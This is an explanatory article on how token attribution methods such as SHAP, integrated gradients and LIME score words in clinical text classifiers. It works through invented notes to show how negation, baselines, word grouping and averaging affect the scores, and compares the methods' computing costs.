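# What token-level feature attribution shows about clinical text classifiers

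## What is a token attribution, and where is it used on clinical text?

Clinicians record much of what they know about a patient in free text, such as admission notes, progress notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. A clinical text classifier takes such text as input and returns a probability, for example that the patient will die during the hospital stay. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one note received 70% and another 10%. Token attribution methods are meant to provide part of the explanation. They score each token, which is a word or piece of a word, for its share in one output of the model. Software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights over the note.

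### From note to probability

Take a short invented note, and a classifier that estimates the chance of death in hospital:

> Pt unresponsive, intubated. Lungs clear. No hx of stroke.

("Pt" is patient, "hx" is history, and an intubated patient has a breathing tube in the windpipe.)

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units a language model reads. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a real intensive-care note in which "intubated" becomes "in", "tub" and "ated", and "unresponsive" becomes "un" and "responsive". The tokenizer also adds a special marker at the start of the text.

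The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. At this stage the first piece of "intubated" can have the same embedding as the preposition "in". A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, then adds context. Each of its layers updates each token's list with information from other tokens' lists. After a few layers, the list for "stroke" can also reflect the "No" three words before it.

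The classifier still has to get from many lists to one number. A common design, which Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, used to detect depression from interview transcripts, takes only the final list for the start marker, $h$, and puts a linear layer on top:

$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are numbers the model learned in training. The raw score $z$ is the logit, which can take any value, and the second formula converts it to a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. If the invented note gets a logit of 0.85, its probability is 0.70. Equal increases in the logit do not produce equal increases in probability. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 takes the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only about one percentage point. An attribution can refer to either scale, so a reader has to know which.

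### The same note with scores

Many attribution methods need a baseline, a reference input to compare the text with. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) uses a sequence of padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Suppose that padding alone gives a logit of −2.20, or a probability of 10%. The note's logit is 3.05 higher, and the method divides this difference among the tokens. The note and the numbers below are invented.

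| Word | Scores of its tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pt | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| unresponsive | un +0.50, responsive +0.90 | +1.40 |
| intubated | in +0.35, tub +0.90, ated +0.35 | +1.60 |
| Lungs | Lun −0.03, gs −0.02 | −0.05 |
| clear | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| No | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| hx of | hx +0.05, of 0.00 | +0.05 |
| stroke | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| punctuation | four marks together | +0.15 |
| Whole note | | +3.05 |

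This model's logit for this note is 3.05 higher than its logit for the padding baseline. The entry for "intubated" is the part of that difference, 1.60, that the method's rule for dividing it assigns to the word's tokens. The number may be different with another model, note, baseline or rule. It does not measure what intubation does to patients. Naylor and colleagues write that the methods in their paper give insight into how a specific model works, but not into the causal structure of the world in which it operates.

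Saliency measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each token's embedding. It is one of the methods that do not divide a total among the tokens. Naylor and colleagues used it for their real note. Green marked "unresponsive" and "intubated", which pushed the model towards predicting death, and red marked "clear" in the description of the lungs.

Developers usually process the raw scores before displaying them. A gradient method yields one score for every number in a token's embedding, and *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes the usual solution of adding these into one score per token. Developers then combine the scores for pieces of words into scores for whole words. Bakumenko and colleagues also keep only the highest score for a word that occurs often, drop scores below a fifth of the largest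 one of the same sign, and show the clinician two short lists, one of terms that raise the risk and one of terms that lower it. These lists are easier to read than thousands of coloured tokens, but they omit some scores, so the numbers no longer add up to the change in the output.

### What is particular about clinical notes

Researchers mostly developed attribution methods for text on ordinary prose, such as film reviews. Clinical notes differ from ordinary prose in ways that affect how readers can interpret highlighted tokens.

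Clinical text varies widely in length. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) counted 104 million notes at the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found a median of 294 words for those by physicians. Intensive care produces far more text. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one academic centre the median progress note by a resident (a doctor in specialist training) was 10,690 characters long, about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. A mortality model may also take in many notes at once. Bakumenko and colleagues join everything that staff wrote in the first 48 hours and cut the result at 8,192 tokens. Text beyond that limit cannot influence the output and gets no score.

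Much of this text is copied or comes from templates. Steinkamp and colleagues counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and found that 50.1% of all words were duplicated. The share rose from 33% in notes from 2015 to 54% in notes from 2020. In the residents' notes that Grattan and colleagues studied, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the author had typed or dictated only 16%. A reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 of these notes against orders, medication records and scan reports, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note still said the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, after staff had restarted it. A highlighted phrase may therefore describe the patient's condition several days earlier. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, which highlighting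 cannot show because a missing statement has no token to colour. Copying also complicates the scores. If the same phrase appears in five joined notes, its influence may be spread over five places, and a display that keeps only the highest score will understate it.

Abbreviations and negation are more familiar problems. Clinicians' shorthand is often ambiguous and varies between authors. Bakumenko and colleagues filter common function words out of their lists, and they had to exempt abbreviations such as "NSR" (normal sinus rhythm, a regular heartbeat). They also join negating words to the term that follows, as in "denies pain". In the invented note, where the words are scored separately, "stroke" has a score of +0.60 although the patient never had one, and "No" has −0.30. A reader who sees only the coloured word "stroke" would conclude the opposite of what the doctor wrote.

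Templates add words that no one chose for the particular patient. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* lists the sections that one hospital's template creates automatically, including allergies, scheduled medications, tubes and lines, and code status (whether staff should attempt resuscitation). A model can use such headings, sometimes sensibly. For example, it can learn that a disease named under "discharge diagnoses" counts for more than the same disease under family history.

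Finally, a note records what staff did as well as what the patient had. "Intubated" records a treatment, but also a doctor's judgement that the patient could not breathe safely alone. In Bakumenko and colleagues' model, the phrases that lowered the predicted risk included "transfer to step-down", a decision to move someone to a less intensive ward. Such traces of judgement can predict outcomes very well. CONCERN, an early warning system that uses record data rather than the wording of notes, deliberately relies on them. It computes hourly risk scores from signs of closer surveillance, including how often and when nurses assess a patient, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* explains that nurses may be worried by subtle changes that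 vital signs do not yet show. When a text classifier gives such a token a high score, it may be relying on the judgement of the same clinicians it is meant to advise.

### Tasks, data and a short history

Classifiers in these studies probably most often predict death in hospital. Others predict length of stay or deterioration on the ward, or assign the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing and statistics. Some classifiers work on speech instead of notes. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026) examines a model that screens for cognitive impairment, an early sign of dementia, from what people say. The paper applies SHAP, a method that hides and restores parts of the input, to this model.

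Much of the work on clinical notes uses records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its de-identified records are available in two databases, MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, to researchers who complete training and sign a data use agreement. According to *M3*, a paper on software for querying the database, MIMIC-IV covers about 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive care stays. The notes are released separately as *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports. Three underscores replace every name, date or other identifying detail, so a model trained on these notes learns from a token pattern that is absent from the notes working hospitals use.

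Attribution was being used on clinical notes by 2019. In *Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes*, Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai (2019) trained models on MIMIC-III to predict mortality and discharge diagnoses. They explained some of the diagnosis predictions with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients between a baseline and the input. In the examples they show, the scores for a model that read words in order were concentrated on the few words after "discharge diagnoses", and the model ignored a second mention of the disease in a phrase such as "no family history". The scores for a comparison model, which treated the note as an unordered bag of words, were spread over key terms throughout the note. The paper gives only selected examples, with no count of how often the pattern held.

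The mortality study by Naylor and colleagues followed in 2021. Their best model, a transformer for long texts called BigBird, reached an AUC of 83.6%, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted word counts, reached 81.1%. Its true word contributions are known, unlike BigBird's, so they can be used to check attribution methods. For one patient, SHAP recovered the top words almost exactly, while LIME, which fits a simple stand-in model around a single prediction, recovered only two of them.

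By 2025 and 2026, papers on medical text routinely used these methods. Bakumenko and colleagues built integrated gradients into a system that predicts mortality from notes and vital signs. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies five attribution methods to abstracts of medical papers. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gets importance scores from a large language model as well as from SHAP and integrated gradients.

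### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explanations from the various attribution methods are commonly judged by two standards, plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They concede that it is unclear what a model's "reasoning process" is. For token scores, we can take a faithful explanation to be one that reflects what the model computes.

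The study of depression interviews by Watawana and colleagues shows the two coming apart. They trained some models only on the participants' answers and others only on the interviewer's questions. On ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews, the transformer that saw nothing but the questions scored 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The one that saw the answers scored 0.79. A second type of model, which assigns a class probability to every word, allowed them to map where the evidence lay, and in the questions-only version it clustered on prompts about family, the past week and work. To a clinician, "talk about your family" in the interviewer's mouth is no symptom of anything, so the highlight is implausible. It is nevertheless a fair picture of the model, which had no words from the participant to go on. (The advantage of the questions is not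 universal. On the test interviews of DAIC-WOZ, an English-language set, the transformer did better with the answers, 0.68 against 0.53.)

The reverse case is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because sensible-looking highlights would mark the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Measuring that degree is still an unsolved problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and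 models.

### What a reader may want from a highlight

A doctor who sees an alarm for the invented patient may want to know what moved the output, such as the breathing tube or a stray mention of stroke. If token scores are faithful, they address this question directly for one note, relative to one baseline.

A researcher may want to know how the model reasons, such as whether it links "No" to "stroke", or whether it treats "intubated" as a sign of severity rather than just a word that often appears in the notes of people who died. The table above fits either account because it shows how much each token contributed but not the steps in between. Papers easily shift from the doctor's question to the researcher's. Bakumenko and colleagues write that their attributions let clinicians check whether "the system's reasoning aligns with domain knowledge", but the attributions only give clinicians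 a list of influential terms.

A hospital considering buying the model wants to know whether it will work on the hospital's own patients and notes. If its doctors write "ETT in place" (for endotracheal tube) where the Boston notes have "intubated", the hospital can't use the score of +1.60 to predict how the model will respond. Some papers nonetheless offer highlights as reassurance. *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* presents its SHAP and LIME analysis as a way to increase "clinical reliability". Bakumenko and colleagues are more careful, listing single-centre evaluation among their limitations and calling for validation at other institutions.

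## How do SHAP and integrated gradients score each token?

In the invented intensive-care note, the token scores added up to a difference of 3.05 logits. Many other sets of scores would have the same total, so a method needs a rule for choosing one. SHAP scores tokens by hiding and restoring them, while integrated gradients (IG) uses gradients between the baseline and the note. Both rules have a solid mathematical justification but can give a large positive score to a symptom the patient does not have.

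### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a text classifier, the members are the tokens and the earnings are the model's output. We write $v(S)$ for the model's output when its input contains only the tokens in the set $S$.

Consider an invented classifier that estimates the probability of a heart attack. For now, "chest pain" counts as a single unit.

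| Visible text | Output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.10 |
| denies | 0.10 |
| chest pain | 0.80 |
| denies chest pain | 0.15 |

To find the Shapley values, start with the empty text and restore the words in every possible order, each in its own place in the sentence. If "chest pain" comes back first, it adds 0.70, and "denies" then takes away 0.65. If "denies" comes back first, it changes nothing, and "chest pain" then adds 0.05. Each word's score is its average over the two orders:

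$$\phi_{\text{chest pain}} = \frac{0.70 + 0.05}{2} = +0.375, \qquad \phi_{\text{denies}} = \frac{-0.65 + 0}{2} = -0.325$$

The scores sum to 0.05, which is the output for the full phrase (0.15) minus the output for the empty text (0.10).

For a text with a set $N$ of $d$ tokens, the score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

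The bracket is the token's marginal contribution, the change in output from adding it to the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before it in a random order. With two units, both fractions are 1/2.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty text.
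- Symmetry: two tokens that make the same contribution to every set of other tokens get the same score.
- Dummy: a token that never changes the output gets zero. ("Denies" has no effect by itself, but it is not a dummy because it changes the output once "chest pain" is visible.)
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and it also explains the odd score for "chest pain". The proof breaks every game into simpler ones, each with one group that adds a fixed amount only when all its members are present. In the example, "chest pain" adds 0.70 by itself, and the pair "denies" and "chest pain" adds a further −0.65 when both are present. The dummy axiom gives all of the 0.70 to "chest pain", while symmetry and efficiency split the −0.65 equally.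 Additivity then allows the parts to be summed, which gives "chest pain" 0.70 − 0.325 = 0.375 and "denies" −0.325.

The axioms therefore require a large positive score for a symptom the patient has just denied. The model handled the negation correctly, since "denies" lowered its output from 0.80 to 0.15. The scores split this reduction equally between "denies" and "chest pain", which still leaves "chest pain" well above zero. For a model that ignored negation and output 0.80 for the full phrase, the scores would be +0.70 for "chest pain" and 0 for "denies". A reader can tell the two models apart by comparing the scores of both terms, but a list of the terms that raise the risk would include "chest pain" for either model.

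SHAP dates from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treated the explanation as a small model of its own,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. They showed that only Shapley values give this model three properties. Local accuracy means that $g$ matches the real model on the full input. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall.

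Local accuracy only requires $g$ to match the model on the full text. In the example, $g$ also matches the model on the empty text, but it gives 0.475 for "chest pain" alone, where the model outputs 0.80, and −0.225 for "denies" alone, which is not a possible probability. The scores are therefore poor predictions of how an edit would change the output. Deleting "denies" from the phrase raises the output by 0.65, twice the size of its score.

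The uniqueness result also requires a fixed $v$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that researchers define $v$ in several ways, and that the resulting scores can differ greatly. For example, some replace the hidden features with fixed values, while others average over values that are likely given the visible features. The scores also depend on the output scale. If the same classifier outputs logits, "chest pain" gets +2.02 and "denies" gets −1.56.

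### Estimating Shapley values for a real note

The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every subset of the tokens, and $d$ tokens have $2^d$ subsets. Two tokens require four outputs, and twenty require about a million. Sarpong and Commey regard exact computation as generally infeasible beyond twenty tokens. For 512 tokens, the input limit of many BERT-type models, there are about $10^{154}$ subsets, so software has to estimate the scores from a small sample of them.

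SHAP needs a way to run the model on a text with tokens missing. According to its documentation, the SHAP software replaces a hidden token with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. It can also replace a whole run of hidden tokens with a single mask. It builds only one text for each subset of hidden tokens and does not average over possible replacements. The mask therefore acts as the baseline, and a different replacement could change the scores.

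The simplest estimate uses a random sample of orders instead of all of them. It is right on average but can be noisy. A single random order would give "chest pain" either 0.70 or 0.05, while the exact value is 0.375. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. For a note of 512 tokens, each order requires about 512 runs of the model.

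*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an equivalent approach that goes back to Guillermo Owen. It makes every other token visible with probability $q$, measures what the scored token adds on average, and then averages over all values of $q$ from 0 to 1. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, speed this up by concentrating on very small and very large subsets, but their method estimates a slightly different quantity. They study how important features are to a model's overall performance, not to its predictions on single notes. They could compute the exact Shapley ranking in four settings, and it was the best guide to which features would hurt the model most if removed in only one of them, so a closer approximation to the Shapley value does not guarantee a better ranking for that purpose.

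Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the estimate into a regression. It hides random sets of tokens, records the outputs, and fits the linear model $g$ to them. Each hidden-or-visible pattern with $s$ visible tokens gets the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

The weight is largest for patterns that show almost nothing or almost everything, where the effect of a single token is easiest to isolate. For the empty and the full text it is infinite, so the software treats these two outputs as constraints that $g$ must match exactly. In the example, the constraints are $\phi_0 = 0.10$ and $\phi_{\text{chest pain}} + \phi_{\text{denies}} = 0.05$. The two remaining patterns have equal weights, so the regression minimises

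$$(0.70 - \phi_{\text{chest pain}})^2 + (0 - \phi_{\text{denies}})^2$$

and its solution is again +0.375 and −0.325. With every pattern included, the regression always gives the exact Shapley values. With a sample it gives an approximation, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the model than sampling each feature's contributions separately.

LIME, which several clinical studies use, is the older method that Kernel SHAP modifies. Both methods hide random words and fit a linear model to the outputs, but LIME gives more weight to versions that resemble the original note and adds a penalty that keeps the linear model simple. The user chooses the weighting and the penalty by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that the usual choices do not produce Shapley values, so the scores may not add up to the output. If LIME gave equal weight to all four versions of the example and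 used no penalty, it would find the same two scores but an intercept of 0.26, and its linear model would give "denies chest pain" an output of 0.31 instead of 0.15. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that all the sampled versions may lie in a region where the model's output is flat, so a word that matters can get no credit.

### Partition SHAP and the choice of groups

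For text, SHAP users often turn to Partition SHAP, which scores groups of tokens before single tokens. It arranges the text as a tree, with the whole note at the top, large chunks below it, then phrases and finally tokens. At each branching it divides the chunk's credit between the parts, using the same averaging as before. The results are Owen values, Shapley-style scores for players who belong to groups. (Liu and colleagues warn against confusing them with Owen's sampling approach above, which estimates ordinary Shapley values.)

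The tree greatly reduces the work, which according to SHAP's documentation grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced. Halving 512 tokens down to single ones takes nine levels. At the lowest level, SHAP must test each of the 512 tokens with 512 combinations of hidden and visible neighbouring chunks, or about 262,000 in all.

However, the way words are grouped can change the scores. Splitting "chest pain" into two words gives the phrase three players. Suppose the classifier reacts only when both "chest" and "pain" are present, so either word alone leaves the output at 0.10. Each row of the following table is calculated correctly, and its scores add up to 0.05, apart from rounding.

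| Rule | denies | chest | pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, no groups | −0.217 | +0.133 | +0.133 |
| Owen values, "chest pain" as a group | −0.325 | +0.188 | +0.188 |
| Owen values, "denies chest" as a group | −0.163 | +0.188 | +0.025 |

The model treats "chest" and "pain" identically, but an awkward grouping gives one more than seven times the score of the other. According to SHAP's documentation, an advantage of keeping closely related tokens together in the tree is that their total score does not depend on the model's output when the software hides only some of them. For linear models, Owen and Shapley values are the same.

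In practice, the software rarely splits a long text into single tokens, because users limit the number of model runs and some chunks are still whole when the limit is reached. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notes that the method often leaves credit on such chunks, and considers this acceptable for text because a contiguous passage makes sense as a unit. In the film reviews that illustrate SHAP's *text plot*, one chunk of 82 tokens has a total of 1.306. To score every token, the software divides the total equally, which here gives each token 0.016. In a clinical note, this could be seriously misleading. If "denies chest pain" remained whole, each of its three words would get +0.017, and "denies" would appear to raise the risk.

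### Integrated gradients

IG starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. The gradient at the note itself can miss important words because a model's output often levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. A mortality model that already predicts a 99% risk of death may behave similarly, with no single word appearing to matter.

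IG avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the note. Let $x_{ik}$ be number $k$ in the embedding of token $i$, and $x'_{ik}$ the corresponding number in the baseline. For a model $F$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik} = (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

The model's input is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the real note at $\alpha = 1$. In between, every token's embedding is the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its real one. A point halfway between the embeddings of a padding token and "intubated" usually doesn't correspond to any word, but the model can process it because an embedding is a list of numbers.

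Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by axioms, as Shapley did:

- Sensitivity: if the baseline and the input differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero. A feature on which the model does not depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they compute it.
- Completeness: the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.
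- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in both the input and the baseline get equal scores.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. The output's rate of change along the line is the sum of all the gradients, each multiplied by the distance $x_{ik} - x'_{ik}$. Adding up that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output. Curved paths also satisfy completeness by the same argument, but among methods that use a single path, only the straight-line method always satisfies symmetry as well. Some methods that average over several paths also satisfy both, including the Shapley approach of restoring features in every order.

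Integrated gradients gives one score for each number in a token's embedding, often 768 per token. Their sum, $\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_k \mathrm{IG}_{ik}$, preserves completeness, but positive and negative scores cancel, so a token with large opposing effects can look unimportant. Some software reports the norm of the vector of scores instead. This avoids the cancellation but discards the sign, and the token scores no longer add up to the change in output.

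A computer cannot take infinitely many steps along the line, so it replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik} \approx (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \tfrac{s}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking completeness each time by adding up the scores, comparing the total with the difference between the two outputs, and increasing $m$ if the two values do not match.

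The phrase "denies chest pain" shows how this works. Let $n$ stand for "denies" and $p$ for "chest pain", with 0 for hidden and 1 for visible. The function

$$f(n,p) = 0.10 + 0.70p - 0.65np$$

reproduces all four outputs in the first table and fills in the values between them. (A real model would have two embeddings here instead of two numbers.) On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal $\alpha$, so

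$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{chest pain}} = \int_0^1 (0.70 - 0.65\alpha)\, d\alpha = +0.375, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{\text{denies}} = \int_0^1 (-0.65\alpha)\, d\alpha = -0.325$$

These are exactly the Shapley values. With 20 steps, the sum formula gives +0.359 and −0.341. Each score is off by only 0.016, but the total is 0.018 instead of 0.05, an error of 65%. At 300 steps the total is within 5%. Notes with strong opposing evidence therefore tend to fail the check first, because their large scores must add up to a small difference. Wrong scores can also pass the check. If a programming error swapped the scores of "denies" and "chest pain", the total would still be 0.05.

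### Why the two methods agree here

The agreement comes from the form of $f$. Each variable appears only to the first power, although variables may multiply each other. Such a function is called multilinear. Owen showed how to build one from the outputs for any set of visible and hidden tokens:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} x_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - x_j)$$

This is the multilinear extension of $v$. If every token $j$ is visible with probability $x_j$, it gives the average output. For the four outputs in the example, it simplifies to the $f$ above. Write $\partial_i f$ for its gradient with respect to $x_i$. Owen's theorem states that the Shapley value is the integral of this gradient along the diagonal, where every token has the same probability $q$ of being visible:

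$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \partial_i f(q, \dots, q)\, dq$$

With an all-zero baseline and an all-one input, this is also the IG formula. Sampling tokens with probability $q$ relies on the same integral. If "denies" is visible with probability $q$, "chest pain" adds $0.70 - 0.65q$ on average, which averages to 0.375 over $q$ from 0 to 1.

A neural network is not multilinear in its embeddings, so the match does not carry over to real classifiers in general. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved that IG and the Shapley value agree for all inputs and baselines only if the function is the sum of a multilinear part and separate functions of each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example of disagreement, using a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives all the credit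 to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Neither method reveals interactions between tokens. The classifier in the example responds to "denies" only in combination with "chest pain". Another model could add 2.02 to the logit for "chest pain" and subtract 1.56 for "denies" regardless of context, and it would have the same Shapley values on the logit scale. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features or the network's logic. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions that score pairs, such as the Shapley-Taylor index and Integrated Hessians, but a 512-token note has 130,816 pairs.

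### From word pieces to words and averages

Developers can add up the scores of a word's pieces without changing the total, but the sum can differ from the score the word would get if the software hid and restored all its pieces together. If "chest" and "pain" in the three-player example stand for two pieces of one word, their separate Shapley values add up to +0.267, while the whole word gets +0.375. The score of "denies" also changes, from −0.217 to −0.325.

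Merging words into phrases gives "denies chest pain" a single score of +0.05, which fairly summarizes the phrase's effect on the output and avoids a misleading highlight on the symptom. But the single score also hides two much larger effects that nearly cancel, so a reader can no longer see whether the model took account of the negation.

In *Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals*, Burton, Farrell and colleagues (2024) applied SHAP to models that predict from British veterinary records whether a dog or cat will die soon. To avoid analysing fragments, they used a threshold to group word pieces into words and phrases. They then compared BERT, a general language model, with PetBERT, which was further trained on veterinary notes. For one animal that survived, the phrase "no evidence fleas" counted towards survival in both models. "SCC L", short for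 a squamous cell carcinoma on the left ear, counted towards death in PetBERT and towards survival in BERT. Grouping made this difference easy to see, but the score for "no evidence fleas" does not show what "no" and "fleas" each contributed.

Burton and colleagues also summarised scores across 1,000 records. To measure the importance of the whole clinical narrative, they added up its token scores, took the absolute value of the sum, and averaged over the records. Positive and negative token scores cancel in the sum, so a narrative consisting only of "denies chest pain" would score as low as one whose words barely affected the model. To list the most influential phrases, they averaged the scores of each phrase that occurred more than once. This probably favours rare phrases such as "generally slowing down with age", because a phrase that occurs once keeps its full score while a common one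 is averaged over many contexts.

Averaging a token's scores over many notes discards the context behind each score. Suppose half of the notes contain only "chest pain", which scores +0.70, and the other half contain "denies chest pain", where "chest pain" scores +0.375. The average of +0.54 describes neither group and doesn't show that the model predicted low risk for the second. A word that pushes the output up in some notes and down in others may average zero. Taking absolute values first prevents this but removes the direction of the effect. An average for the token "in" can also mix the preposition with the first piece of "intubated".

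Word rankings can also depend on how scores are combined across documents. In an example from SHAP's documentation, summing absolute scores over ten film reviews ranks the word "a" very high, partly because it is so common. Using each token's largest score instead changes the ranking. In hospital notes, a sum would similarly favour template headings that appear in every document, while a maximum could rank a word first because of a single unusual patient.

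### Computing costs

The methods differ greatly in how often they have to run the model. The following figures are for one note of 512 tokens.

| Method | Runs of the model | Needs gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | about $10^{154}$ | no |
| Sampling 100 random orders | about 51,000 | no |
| Partition SHAP, split down to single tokens | about 262,000 | no |
| LIME with 200 samples | 200 | no |
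| IG with 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300, each with a gradient calculation | yes |

Users can reduce the number of combinations SHAP tests by accepting noisier scores or larger chunks of text. The gap in computation between SHAP and integrated gradients (IG) widens with longer notes. At 8,192 tokens, the limit in Bakumenko and colleagues' mortality system, a complete Partition SHAP analysis would need about 67 million combinations. The number of IG steps does not depend directly on length, although each step takes longer on a longer text.

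Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, measured running times on MIMIC-IV, using diagnosis codes and laboratory results instead of notes. They estimated that explaining mortality predictions for all 137,778 patients would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP (about 8 seconds per patient) and 64 hours with LIME (about 1.7 seconds). IG with 50 steps was 36% faster than LIME. Eight seconds may be acceptable for a doctor checking one prediction, but not for an audit of a whole hospital's records. Fan and colleagues advise against using SHAP and LIME on deep clinical models. Burton and colleagues warn that the computation SHAP requires may limit its use on large datasets and in real time.

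IG needs access to the model's embeddings and gradients. A hospital that sends notes to a vendor's system and gets back only a probability can't use IG, but it can still use SHAP or LIME.

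## How does the choice of baseline change the result?

When a doctor asks why a patient's predicted risk is high, SHAP and integrated gradients can only explain why it is higher than the risk for a baseline, such as an empty page, an average patient or the same patient in good health. The mathematics doesn't determine which baseline to use. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article on image classifiers, points out that completeness, the property that the scores sum to the difference between the two predictions, holds for any baseline. Scores can therefore pass a completeness check even when the baseline doesn't fit the doctor's question.

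### One note, three sets of scores

The baseline's effect is easiest to see in an invented model that adds token contributions to a starting logit of −5. "Intubated" adds 1.6, "fever" adds 0.9, "the" adds 0.1 and "stable" subtracts 0.4. A note with these four words gets a logit of −2.8, which is a 5.7% risk of death. Each contribution is a linear function of the token's embedding, so a zero vector contributes nothing, and a token's IG score is its contribution minus that of the baseline embedding at the same position.

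Developers can replace the zero baseline with a validation mean, which is the average input embedding over the validation set (the data they hold back for tuning the model). In this model, the mean embedding contributes as much as the average token in the validation notes. Suppose this contribution is 1.0 when the notes come from intensive care and 0.2 when they come from a general ward.

| Token | Zero vector | Intensive care mean | Ward mean |
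|---|---|---|---|
| intubated | +1.6 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| fever | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| the | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| stable | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Total | +2.2 | −1.8 | +1.4 |
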